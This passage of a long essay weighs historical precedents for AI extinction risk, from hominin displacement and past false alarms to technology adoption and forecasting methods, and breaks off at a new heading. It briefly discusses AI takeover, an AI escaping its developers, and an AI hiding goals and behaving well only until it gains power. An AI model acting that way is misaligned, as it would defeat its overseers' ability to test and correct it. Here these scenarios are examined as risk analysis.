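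He can reply that the displacement was slow, and that first movers have gained less each time. *Outside View of Singularity* offers three explanations for that decline, but not all of them apply to AI.

The economy now doubles in fewer generations, which gives a successful lineage less time to crowd out the others. At 25 years a generation, the hunting economy doubled in about 9,000 generations, the farming economy in 36, and today's economy in less than one. Hanson admits that this explanation depends heavily on the length of a generation, and developers can copy an AI far faster than people can raise a child.

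People have also become better at sharing information, so latecomers can copy an innovation before its inventors displace them. Locals adopted farming quickly enough to survive, but earlier hominids could not adopt a better brain. Rival AI developers may be able to copy one another, in which case Hanson is probably right that no single AI will take over. But people can't copy an AI's speed, so in that respect they would be like the earlier hominids.

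The third explanation is interdependence. Britain gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe because their economies were so closely linked. Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum that robots well integrated into the human economy would be unlikely to exterminate anyone, for much the same reason that tall people don't plot against short ones. He also accepts that wages might fall too low for most people to live on. They would then have to depend on income from land and businesses they owned, and an economy that no longer needed their work would protect them less than interdependence protected Britain's neighbours.

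Hanson's figures therefore bear mostly on whether one AI will gain a large lead over the others. The second species argument is about whether AIs together could displace people, and on that question the first transition is a counterexample to his generalisation. But that is one case out of three, and it doesn't by itself show that AI will follow the same pattern.

### Hanania and the record of technology

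Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, appeals to technology in general, writing that it is difficult to think of many technologies that people used voluntarily and that left the world worse off in the long run. His base rate is the share of voluntarily used technologies that did lasting net harm. Counting only voluntary use leaves out most weapons. Cigarettes and leaded petrol are obvious candidates for lasting net harm, so the number of harmful technologies is not zero, but it is small.

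People often cite this record as a reason to think AI won't kill everyone. Hanania uses it more carefully, to argue that *if* AI doesn't destroy humanity it will be hugely beneficial, so scaring politicians into delaying it could do great harm. His precedent is nuclear power, which Hanson also cites. So does the AI researcher Andrew Ng, whose *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) blames exaggerated fear of nuclear plants for millions of premature deaths. This is the optimists' best answer to anyone who thinks a false alarm is harmless. It shows that delay can do harm, but it doesn't show how likely AI is to cause extinction.

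For that, Hanania relies on a calculation. He lists eight reasons why pessimists might be wrong, such as steeply diminishing returns to intelligence or alignment turning out to be easy, and assigns each a probability between 10% and 35% that he says he made up. Any one of them would be enough to defeat the pessimists. Multiplying the chances that each reason fails gives

0.75 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.12

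or a 12% chance that humanity ends. He then allows a 40% chance that nothing could prevent it and a 40% chance that politics would block any solution, which leaves about 4% for a risk that people can do something about. He considers that high enough to justify working on the problem.

The multiplication assumes the eight reasons are independent. Hanania concedes that one of them looks like a special case of another and that two more are close in meaning. Dropping one from each pair raises the result from 12% to about 25%. A reader also pointed out that a pessimist could list many ways AI might kill everyone and multiply in the other direction. Hanania's remaining argument is that whoever tells the elaborate story has the burden of proof, as with science fiction. That is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't establish a probability either.

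### The coffee argument

The simplest and most popular argument from history is that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so fears about AI are misplaced. HumanProgress' *Pessimists Archive Podcast Ep 9 Coffee* recounts that Charles II of England announced a ban on coffee houses in December 1675, complaining of their "very evil and dangerous effects" and of the time tradesmen wasted in them.

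In a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tries to work out what this argument could mean. He says the literal version is no better than arguing that AI must be a fish because someone was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish. He then tries more charitable readings.

Coffee might serve as an existence proof that people sometimes worry about nothing. Everyone knew that already, so the example changes nobody's estimate.

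The example might instead be meant to bring to mind a long list of moral panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. Read this way, it at least points to a base rate. But Alexander can just as easily list dangers that people ignored, such as tobacco, leaded petrol, OxyContin and the tensions that led to the First World War. To draw a conclusion about AI from either list, someone would have to show whether needless panics are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander doubts that anyone has done this and suspects it may be impossible.

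The coffee example could also be meant as a sample of one. If someone picked a past fear at random and it turned out to be groundless, that would be slight evidence that most fears are. But people who cite coffee have usually gone looking for a false alarm, which makes the example weaker evidence. Alexander compares this with hearing that Russia has good tanks. Coming from a neutral observer, that is weak evidence that Russia will win its war with Ukraine, but coming from someone looking for points in Russia's favour, it is almost worthless, because that person would always find something.

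Alexander finds the same form in Russell's story about Rutherford's mistake over nuclear chain reactions. Paraphrased unkindly, the argument is that at least one thing was possible, so superintelligent AI is possible too. The story could also remind readers of other failed predictions of impossibility, such as those about flying machines, but experts have also called perpetual motion impossible and been right. Unlike the coffee argument, the story has a modest use as an answer to someone who treats a leading scientist's word as settling what is impossible, since one mistake shows that such scientists can be wrong.

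People still make this argument. In September 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) linked to a post by the engineer Bryan Cantrill, who was responding to a report that many Anthropic researchers think AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Cantrill recalls causing needless panic among less technical friends in his youth, and warns against doing it again. His story has some force as advice about how experts should talk to the public, but it is another single case, which is weak evidence about AI.

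### False alarms and missed ones

Deciding which past alarms were false is hard because the answer depends on whether one judges them by what happened or by whether people later regretted it. Alexander notes that kings feared coffee houses would foster revolution, and that people did organise revolutions in them. Algon33, in *the doomers were right*, extends the point to machines that put textile workers out of work and books that weakened the habit of memorising poems. In such cases the predicted change happened, but later generations decided they didn't mind it.

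Tobacco shows how the argument from false alarms can go wrong. Mattison and Schneider (1950) opened their magazine article *The Facts about Cigarettes and Your Health* by remarking that Americans "fall too easily for startling rumors and alarms", and gave Orson Welles's Martian broadcast and flying saucers as examples. The US surgeon general officially warned about smoking in 1964, and according to KALW (2014), the warning's effects on policy took decades to unfold. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of cases in which authorities mostly acted too late, has a chapter on leaded petrol.

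Somebody warned of the danger in both of these cases, though people usually call them missed alarms. Both therefore belong in the denominator of the false-alarm rate, as true alarms that too few people heeded, and leaving them out makes the rate look higher than it is. The rate doesn't include dangers that nobody warned about.

A few researchers have tried to count false alarms. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature for cases that critics had called regulatory false alarms. They found 88 and agreed that only four were false alarms. By Dialogue Earth's account, about a third of the 88 were real risks and another third were still unresolved. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria were questionable and counted many highly uncertain risks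 as real.

Even if every verdict were right, 4 out of 88 would not be the rate of false alarms, because the list contains only alarms that somebody had already dismissed. It measures how often such dismissals hold up. The European Environment Agency's cases have the opposite bias. Hansen and Tickner say in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that most of them are false negatives, cases where warnings existed and nobody acted. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency looked for needless precautions to include in its first volume and found none strong enough, though it named the Y2K computer bug as one to examine later. Y2K would be hard to classify because programmers spent years correcting the faulty dates, so the lack of serious trouble at New Year 2000 may mean that the alarm worked.

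The sociologist Allan Mazur came closest to a fair count of true and false alarms. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* explains that he judged 31 health controversies from 1948 to 1971 with a generation of hindsight. An earlier researcher had picked the cases because they were public controversies, so the sample could include both true and false warnings. Mazur found that warnings from scientists working in the normal way at orthodox institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen advocates. That gives some reason to consider who is raising an alarm before judging it by the average. But his cases are about health, not extinction, and they leave out dangers that never became controversies, so his count doesn't establish whether people panic needlessly more often than they ignore real threats.

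Warnings about AI are even harder to score. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* describes how the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the 1950s and 1960s that thinking machines could destroy humanity. If he meant machines more capable than the ones he knew, it would have been too early to count his warning as a false alarm in 1980, when such machines did not exist, and the warning is still unresolved.

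## The view that neither kind of precedent yields a probability

Some critics don't think the extinction of other hominids makes an AI catastrophe likely, or that harmless inventions make it unlikely. Some of these critics doubt that anyone can justify a probability for such a catastrophe.

### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Matthew Barnett, one of the Mechanize authors who complained about Yudkowsky and Soares's parables, had already objected in 2024 to most of the analogies people use for AI risk, including comparisons with aliens, engineered viruses and the sorcerer's apprentice. One of his examples was a comparison relayed by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra. It likens training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which might tear off somebody's face as an adult however well its owners bring it up.

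Barnett accepts that the chimpanzee shows the logical possibility of misalignment, in which an AI's goals conflict with what its makers intended. But he asks why it should be a better guide to what is plausible than a golden retriever, which people also raise from infancy. He suspects that people who cite the chimpanzee leave out the retriever because it would undermine their point. Citing Pope's objections, he likewise asks why we should judge the plausibility of misalignment by human evolution rather than by how people learn within their own lifetimes.

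He also accuses pessimists of a double standard. He says they readily explain why AI is unlike Google Maps, which programmers designed by hand, but don't examine the chimpanzee analogy as closely. In his experience, they object more when he compares AI to domesticated animals than when he compares it to aliens, even though nobody has observed an alien.

The retriever doesn't show that AI will be safe, because it is also a single case. Choosing between the retriever and the chimpanzee means asking why they differ. Dogs are the product of selective breeding, which Boudry and Friederich compared to AI development, while a captive chimpanzee has the genes of a wild animal. People can find out whether training an AI is more like breeding a dog or taming a chimpanzee only by studying how AI training works. This is close to Barnett's view that analogies can help to explain an idea, but that arguments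 should depend on concrete evidence and detailed models.

Several readers doubted that anyone could build such a model without analogies. Barnett had written that he expected AIs to be "born directly into our society" and people to shape them to fill human roles. One reader replied that this compares AIs to children without admitting it, and that an open analogy is better because everyone can see and attack the assumption. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage as an evocative picture, not an argument.

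Another reader objected that Barnett had called his picture a straightforward extrapolation of current trends without explaining which trends would continue or why. Barnett admitted that he had no detailed model yet. His advice is still sound if every model rests partly on analogy, because a model breaks the comparison into claims that people can check separately. Researchers can't test whether AI is like a dog, but they can test whether a training method makes existing systems more obedient.

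A third reader suggested that an analogy and a reference class differ only in degree, and that a set of past cases is a good reference class to the extent that people don't dispute it. By that standard, neither hominids nor inventions are a good reference class for AI.

### Induction, deduction and judgment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They are content for academics or companies to forecast extinction, but they think governments should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster who wants to influence policy must therefore be able to convince a sceptic, and Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to try: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and subjective judgment.

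Induction works well for car insurance. Insurers look at past accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, a difference they can tolerate. Induction works less well for politics. Forecasters considering in 2015 whether Greece would leave the eurozone could have counted failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is far less like anything in the past than a Greek exit was. They consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, and conclude that none helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

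A good theory can make up for missing cases, as with asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how much rarer impacts become as their energy increases. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

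Suppose, using invented figures, that impacts of a certain energy happen once every ten years and that each tenfold increase in energy makes them ten times rarer. If catastrophe requires 100,000 times that energy, a catastrophic impact happens about once in a million years, a risk of about 0.01% per century. A sceptic can challenge the observations, the extrapolation or the threshold separately.

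AI has no equivalent. Developers see small failures of control, but no established theory connects how often a model disobeys in a test with how often one would take over the world. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it must do as many computations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far shakier than those about asteroids. Even a correct estimate would only help show when such an AI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

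That leaves judgment, which they regard as guesswork. In a 2022 tournament, for example, a high estimate from the AI experts was at least 100 times a low one from the professional forecasters. A good track record is not enough reason to trust a forecaster, since someone who predicts elections well has not shown any skill at predicting the arrival of aliens.

Track records also don't show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, answering separate sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same, except that G never goes below a floor ε of 1% and so exaggerates every smaller risk.

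Only a share ε of the questions fall below the floor. On those, F's expected advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It is of order ε² under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome. Averaged over all the questions, the advantage shrinks to ε² or ε³. Luck moves an average score over N questions by about √(0.1/N), so F reliably beats G only when N is of the order of

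1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

With ε at 0.01, that means about a hundred million forecasts or a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on every question above 1% and most of the luck would cancel out. It would then take about 10/ε², or 100,000, forecasts under either rule. That is still far more than people usually make, so the practical point still holds.

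### What electrification can show

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made their own historical argument, though they still list the 2024 piece among their foundational essays in *At a glance*, a guide to their main essays. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained little by putting electric power into buildings designed for steam. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

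In 2024 the two had accepted that past breakthroughs and catastrophes offer "qualitative insights", though not numbers. Electrification, for example, suggests that a powerful technology may bring little benefit until people reorganise their work, so anyone forecasting the effects of AI should ask what hospitals or law firms would have to change. One case is enough to raise that question, which evidence about hospitals and law firms can then answer. To estimate a base rate, forecasters would also need a count of comparable technologies and a reason to include AI among them.

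Narayanan and Kapoor present their argument as the first kind. They write that they haven't tried to quantify probabilities, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they describe the argument's core as a causal account of how technology affects society. But they also call slow change their "median outcome", which means they give faster change at most a 50% chance. And they assume that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies to spread the same way unless specific evidence shows otherwise, which is how a prior from a reference class works.

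This is consistent with their 2024 argument, in which they accepted forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects because those are neither unique nor rare. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to change the economy. Past technologies can therefore be a reasonable reference class for estimating how quickly AI will spread, but almost no help in estimating how likely it is to cause extinction.

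The forecast also has an exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan again cited the 40 years that factories needed and said that reorganising work around AI would take decades unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. The exception could soon matter if the companies in Clark's statement are right that they could be close to automating AI research. Even then, Narayanan expects progress to depend on things outside the laboratory, such as medical trials that take 10 to 15 years. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will gather evidence on both self-improvement and the spread of AI.

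Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this for deliberate misuse, writing in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker needn't wait for organisations to change. Presumably an AI that had escaped its developers needn't wait either, so electrification is a poor guide to the takeover that pessimists fear.

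Narayanan and Kapoor's separate argument about takeover is that organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so they would soon shut down a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly. This argument doesn't rely on historical precedent, but it assumes the tests would catch an AI that behaves well only until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem that developers can handle.

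### Whether an unknown risk is a low one

Steven Byrnes thinks Narayanan and Kapoor treat an unknowable probability as if it were low. They want governments to choose policies that help "even if the risk is negligible". Byrnes asks why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The lack of a reference class undermines an estimate of 0.01% as much as one of 10%. He also complains that they list reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as worried people being more likely to take up the subject, but omit reasons forecasters might underestimate it.

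In a footnote, they had answered the complaint about bias by arguing that people who use high estimates to justify restrictions on freedom have to defend those estimates. That is a reasonable rule about who must justify a policy, and it could hold even if the risk were high. But they also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that prediction needs evidence too. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with an estimate of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism. That implies a limit near 0.015%, which is surprisingly definite given that they think such numbers have no basis.

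*AI as Normal Technology* moves somewhat closer to Byrnes's position by calling for policies that would at least do no harm if its own assumptions proved wrong. It still recommends cautiously promoting open releases of AI models, while acknowledging that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that people don't know whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. In terms of the two-factor formula, much of their doubt is about whether the mechanism can work. Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Later measurements settled the matter. The astronomers could estimate a probability because they already had some measurements and a theory of orbits, and they had no reason to treat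 the risk as zero before the later measurements came in.

### Forecasting without a reference class

Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends putting numbers on unique events. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that this is possible in principle, so the dispute is about whether the numbers are useful to governments. Hickman points out that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in words such as "negligible" that readers interpret differently. Her main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Forecasters on Metaculus gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and had reached 70% by 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine".

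This success is a possibility proof for crowd forecasting, but one success picked after the outcome was known can't show how often crowds forecast well. The forecasters also had many earlier invasions to learn from and found out within months whether they were right.

Hickman argues more convincingly that numbers help people find out where they disagree. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. The worried person had given it an 80% chance and raises theirs only to 10.2%.

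The sceptic's estimates are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, already implies a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate of one in a million. To be consistent, the sceptic should have either started higher or moved to at most one in 10,000 after the attack. If the sceptic had said only that the risk was "negligible" and later that it was "worrying", nobody could have spotted the mistake. But correcting it wouldn't show whose estimate was closer to the truth, because one in a million and 10% can each belong to a consistent set of beliefs.

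## What the fossil and genetic record says about the displaced hominids

The second species argument and Alexander's count of a dozen successions both assume that more capable hominids displaced less capable ones. The evidence for this is best for the Neanderthals, though specialists still disagree about how large a part *Homo sapiens* played in their disappearance. For most other hominids it is thin or points elsewhere. (Specialists now call members of the human line "hominins", because "hominid" also covers the other great apes.)

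### Who lived alongside *Homo sapiens*

*Homo sapiens* appeared in Africa roughly 300,000 years ago, when several other kinds of human were alive.

| Hominid | Last known from | Latest evidence (years ago) | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | Africa, Europe, Asia | Over 200,000, or about 100,000 | Which fossils belong to it |
| *Homo erectus* | Java | 117,000–108,000 | Long disputed, now fairly firm |
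| *Homo luzonensis* | Philippines | About 67,000 | All the fossils come from one cave |
| *Homo floresiensis* | Flores, Indonesia | About 50,000 | The youngest bones may be 60,000 years old |
| Neanderthals | Europe | 41,000–39,000 | A few claims of later survivors |
| Denisovans | Asia | No agreed date | Very few fossils |

A seventh species, *Homo naledi*, lived in southern Africa, but its fossils also cover too short a period to show when it died out. *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader's Cave)* (2025) gives the dates for the Asian islands. The Neanderthal dates are the most secure because there are so many. *Buca della Iena and Grotta del Capriolo* (2025), a study of two Italian sites, dates the Neanderthals' disappearance across Europe to around 40,000 years ago, while allowing that some groups may have lasted longer.

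These dates rule out one supposed displacement, that of *Homo erectus* on Java. *Homo sapiens* reached the island about 60,000 years ago, some 50,000 years after the last known *Homo erectus* there.

### Climate

*Past Extinctions of Homo Species Coincided with Increased Vulnerability to Climatic Change* (Raia, Mondanaro and colleagues, 2020) argues that climate was the main cause of extinction in the genus *Homo*. The study combined 2,754 dates for six species with a model of past temperature, rainfall and plant growth. It then divided each species' history into periods and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the species' full range of climates it occupied in each period.

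The score fell sharply for *Homo erectus*, *Homo heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals in the last period before they disappeared. It didn't fall for *Homo sapiens*, or for two early species that probably evolved into later ones.

A stronger rival could cause the same fall by confining a species to part of its territory, but Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* did not occupy significantly less land shortly before they went extinct, and the territory of *Homo erectus* shrank long before any rival human arrived. Raia and colleagues conclude that only the Neanderthals could have competed directly with *Homo sapiens*, and that this probably added to the danger from climate.

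Raia and colleagues' case is weaker for the older species, whose final periods are around 100,000 years long, so many other events could have gone undetected within them. For Neanderthals the periods are only one or two thousand years long, but *Homo sapiens* was already in Europe during the last of them. The researchers therefore repeated part of the analysis using the climates Neanderthals had preferred before *Homo sapiens* arrived. Neanderthals still appeared more vulnerable than *Homo sapiens* to the later climate changes.

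A University of Cologne model of Spain and Portugal, which *Archaeology* magazine described in December 2025, also suggests that Neanderthals were very sensitive to swings between cold and warm climates. In most runs of the model, Neanderthals never met *Homo sapiens*.

### Small numbers and chance

Neanderthals may also have died out because there were so few of them. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, simulated Neanderthal populations with no competitors, giving them birth and death rates estimated from modern humans so that nothing in the model made them inferior. Inbreeding alone endangered only populations of about 50. A larger danger was the Allee effect, in which people in a sparse population have trouble finding mates. The model expresses it as

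E = p₀ × N / (N + A)

where E is the share of women who give birth in a year, p₀ is that share when mates are easy to find, N is the size of the population and A is the strength of the effect. With 1,000 people and A at about 300, all ten simulated populations died out within 10,000 years. If a third of women would otherwise give birth each year, the formula lowers the share to about a quarter. The average gap between births rises from three years to four, which is well within the range for recent hunter-gatherers.

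This is a how-possibly explanation in Dray's sense, and it leaves the timing unexplained. Genetic studies suggest that Neanderthal numbers had been low for about 400,000 years, so if small numbers alone were enough to cause extinction within 10,000 years, Neanderthals should have disappeared much earlier. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that *Homo sapiens* may have made matters worse simply by settling between Neanderthal groups and isolating them. *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3* (Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2026) found, according to ScienceAlert, that the areas best suited to Neanderthals were less well connected than those best suited to *Homo sapiens*, so a group in trouble had fewer neighbours to turn to.

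Ancient DNA has since weakened the idea of a slow genetic decline. For *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (2026), Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues recovered DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France shortly before the extinction. They found no sign of mating between close relatives, and harmful mutations had not built up over time. Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, says in Day's *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (2026) that this population "does not seem to be dying out".

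Neanderthals may have died out quickly. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026) estimates from DNA that their breeding population fell rapidly after about 45,000 years ago and reached its lowest point about 3,000 years later. Such a rapid decline could have begun too late to leave much genetic damage in the individuals whose bones survive. It also coincided with the spread of *Homo sapiens* through Europe, but we can't tell from the timing alone whether competition or a period of bad climate caused it.

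### Absorption by interbreeding

Modern humans and Neanderthals had children together, so some Neanderthals have living descendants. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) calculates that small, repeated waves of immigrants could have replaced almost all Neanderthal genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years, even without violence or any advantage over the Neanderthals.

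If that happened, the last Neanderthals should have had *Homo sapiens* among their recent ancestors. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues looked for such ancestry and found none, although scientists now have suitable DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago. All 13 *Homo sapiens* from Eurasia whose genomes are more than 40,000 years old do have Neanderthal ancestry.

One possible reason for the difference is that children of mixed couples mostly grew up among *Homo sapiens*. That would still be absorption, but not the kind in the model, where immigrants gradually change Neanderthal groups from within. Sixteen individuals are too few to rule out such changes everywhere.

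### Competition with *Homo sapiens*

Two groups compete hardest when they need the same resources. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) matched dated sites to simulated climates and found that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* used similar environments. It concluded that competition with *Homo sapiens*, rather than climate, drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

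Recent simulations led a University of Cantabria team to conclude that the spread of *Homo sapiens* also contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction, while links between Neanderthal groups helped them survive, according to ABC Color's *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con la desaparición neandertal* (2026). *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens' dispersal*, apparently an early version of the same study, explains that the researchers estimated how many people and how much game each part of Europe could support, then simulated Neanderthal and *Homo sapiens* bands living there under different assumptions. Anthropology.net's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) reports that climate rarely drove the Neanderthals extinct unless the *Homo sapiens* population grew large.

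A simulation's results depend on its assumptions. Vaesen and colleagues noted in 2019 that earlier models had confirmed, "not surprisingly", that Neanderthals would probably die out if *Homo sapiens* was superior. The Cantabria result is more informative because the researchers varied the conditions, but it can't show which simulated Europe resembles the real one.

*An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt, 2021) reports a survey of 216 specialists, who were divided about the role of competition in the Neanderthals' disappearance. Respondents rated the contribution of each possible cause from 0 to 6. Demographic causes averaged 3.41, environmental ones 3.08 and competitive advantages of *Homo sapiens* 2.40. Small population size scored highest, at 4.44. Superior cognition, the advantage that matters most for the comparison with AI, scored 2.19, the second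 lowest of eleven specific causes. Social advantages scored 3.19.

Sahlins and Osborne (2026), in *News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties*, suggest that theories of Neanderthal extinction often reflect the fears of their own time. The survey tested for a related bias by comparing respondents' answers with their attitudes to social hierarchy and to other species, and found no correlation. This is mildly reassuring about the experts, but the survey didn't test other people who use their theories.

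The only other promising candidate for displacement by *Homo sapiens* is *Homo floresiensis*, a small, small-brained species. *Taphonomic analysis at Liang Bua* (2026) finds no sign that it used fire, and suggests that it scavenged pygmy elephants after Komodo dragons had eaten the best parts. *Homo sapiens* was plainly more capable. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4-3 Southern Dispersal* (2026) places the change from *Homo floresiensis* to *Homo sapiens* at Liang Bua cave between 50,000 and 47,000 years ago. But the pygmy elephants disappeared at the same time, and a volcanic eruption separates the remains of the two species. The loss of the elephants alone might have doomed a species that fed on their carcasses.

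### Competition among earlier hominids

Alexander's dozen successions also include species that vanished before *Homo sapiens* existed. *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (van Holstein and Foley, 2024) looks for signs of competition across the whole human line. It estimates when 17 species began and ended, and tests whether extinctions became more or less frequent as the number of coexisting species changed.

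In *Homo*, extinction was less frequent when more species were alive, the opposite of what competition between similar species should produce. Van Holstein and Foley suggest that one innovative species sometimes replaced several others at about the same time, so that extinctions continued as the number of species fell. *Homo erectus* may have replaced earlier forms of *Homo* in this way, and *Homo sapiens* may have replaced later ones. Van Holstein and Foley say they can't rule out climate, because their models did not compare its effect with that of competition. For the older genera *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus*, they found no clear link between extinction and the number of species.

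The result for *Homo* also depends on some doubtful dates. Fossils rarely preserve the first or last members of a species, so van Holstein and Foley used two models to extend each species' time range. The pattern had a probability above 99% under those models, but they also dated the extinction of both *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals to about 10,000 years ago or later, long after the latest secure fossils. With published dates, the probability was 77%. Even those dates place the extinction of *Homo erectus* at 30,000 years ago and *Homo floresiensis* at 20,000, much later than recent dating suggests. Earlier dates might spread the extinctions out and weaken the evidence for a single replacement.

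### How the count depends on definitions

The same record can yield almost any rate.

| What counts as a displacement, and among which hominids | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A later species outlived it, among all earlier species in van Holstein and Foley's list | 16 of 16 | 100% |
| It no longer exists as a separate population, among those known to have interbred with *Homo sapiens* | 2 of 2 | 100% |
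| Competition with *Homo sapiens* may have contributed, among the true extinctions in Raia and colleagues' data | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| *Homo sapiens* plausibly drove it to extinction, among the seven contemporaries named above | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| *Homo sapiens* plausibly drove it to extinction, leaving out absorption, among all earlier members of the genus | 1 of about 18 | 6% |

The first figure is close to Alexander's, but it is very weak evidence that these species lost a contest with other species. Only one species of the human line is alive, so each of the others must have vanished while another lived on. The count would be the same if climate had killed all sixteen, or if some had evolved into their successors, as Raia and colleagues think two early species did.

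The last figure comes from Zach Freitas-Groff, who has collected reference classes for AI risk. His only case is the Neanderthals. He left out *Homo floresiensis* because he found the evidence too rough, and he thought the whole count too unclear to use as a separate estimate.

His caution is justified, because most of his eighteen species had died out before *Homo sapiens* appeared. *Homo sapiens* could not have displaced them, so they lower the rate but are not evidence about what happens when a more capable species arrives. He also counts only displacement by *Homo sapiens*, although an earlier species may have displaced another. Populations absorbed through interbreeding are also a problem, because AIs cannot have children with people and absorption therefore has no obvious counterpart in the AI case. Leaving an absorbed population out of the displacements but keeping it in the total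 counts it as one that escaped displacement.

### What one case can prove

A possibility proof needs only one case, so doubts about the other hominids don't weaken it. Even if climate killed *Homo erectus* and nobody ever learns what happened to the Denisovans, the Neanderthals could still have disappeared because *Homo sapiens* arrived. Calculating a base rate, however, requires deciding whether *Homo sapiens* displaced each hominid in the class. With seven contemporaries, reclassifying *Homo floresiensis* alone as displaced would double the rate from 14% to 29%.

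The Neanderthal case is good evidence that an established human population can disappear partly because another moves in. Live Science's *Did we kill the Neanderthals?* describes a combination of causes that includes *Homo sapiens*, and the recent simulations fit that account. The evidence that *Homo sapiens* prevailed by being cleverer is much weaker. Better-connected groups or larger numbers may have mattered more. Pessimists can use either explanation too, since AIs might also be numerous and well coordinated.

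The number of people alive today also limits the comparison. Estimates of the Neanderthal population range from 5,000 to 70,000, while there are about eight billion people. Trouble finding mates and unlucky runs of births might explain much of what happened to the Neanderthals, but they don't threaten a population more than 100,000 times as large. The case proves that newcomers can help drive a small, scattered population to extinction, and pessimists need another argument to extend that conclusion to a large one.

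### No hominid built its successor

The most important difference from AI is that no earlier hominid designed, trained or could inspect its successor. Neanderthals couldn't shape what *Homo sapiens* wanted, test a few of them in isolation before the rest entered Europe, or correct the ones that behaved badly. Developers can do something like each of these with an AI.

How much this difference helps depends on whether training gives AIs the goals developers intend and whether tests would expose an AI that was hiding other goals, neither of which can be determined from fossils.

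Some other differences make the AI case look safer, at least at first. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* hunted the same animals on the same land, whereas AIs need electricity and computer chips, and for now they depend on people for both. But Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* overlapped in northwestern Europe for perhaps 7,000 years, and people may have far less time to notice that they are losing control to AIs and respond.

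## What a record without catastrophe can rule out

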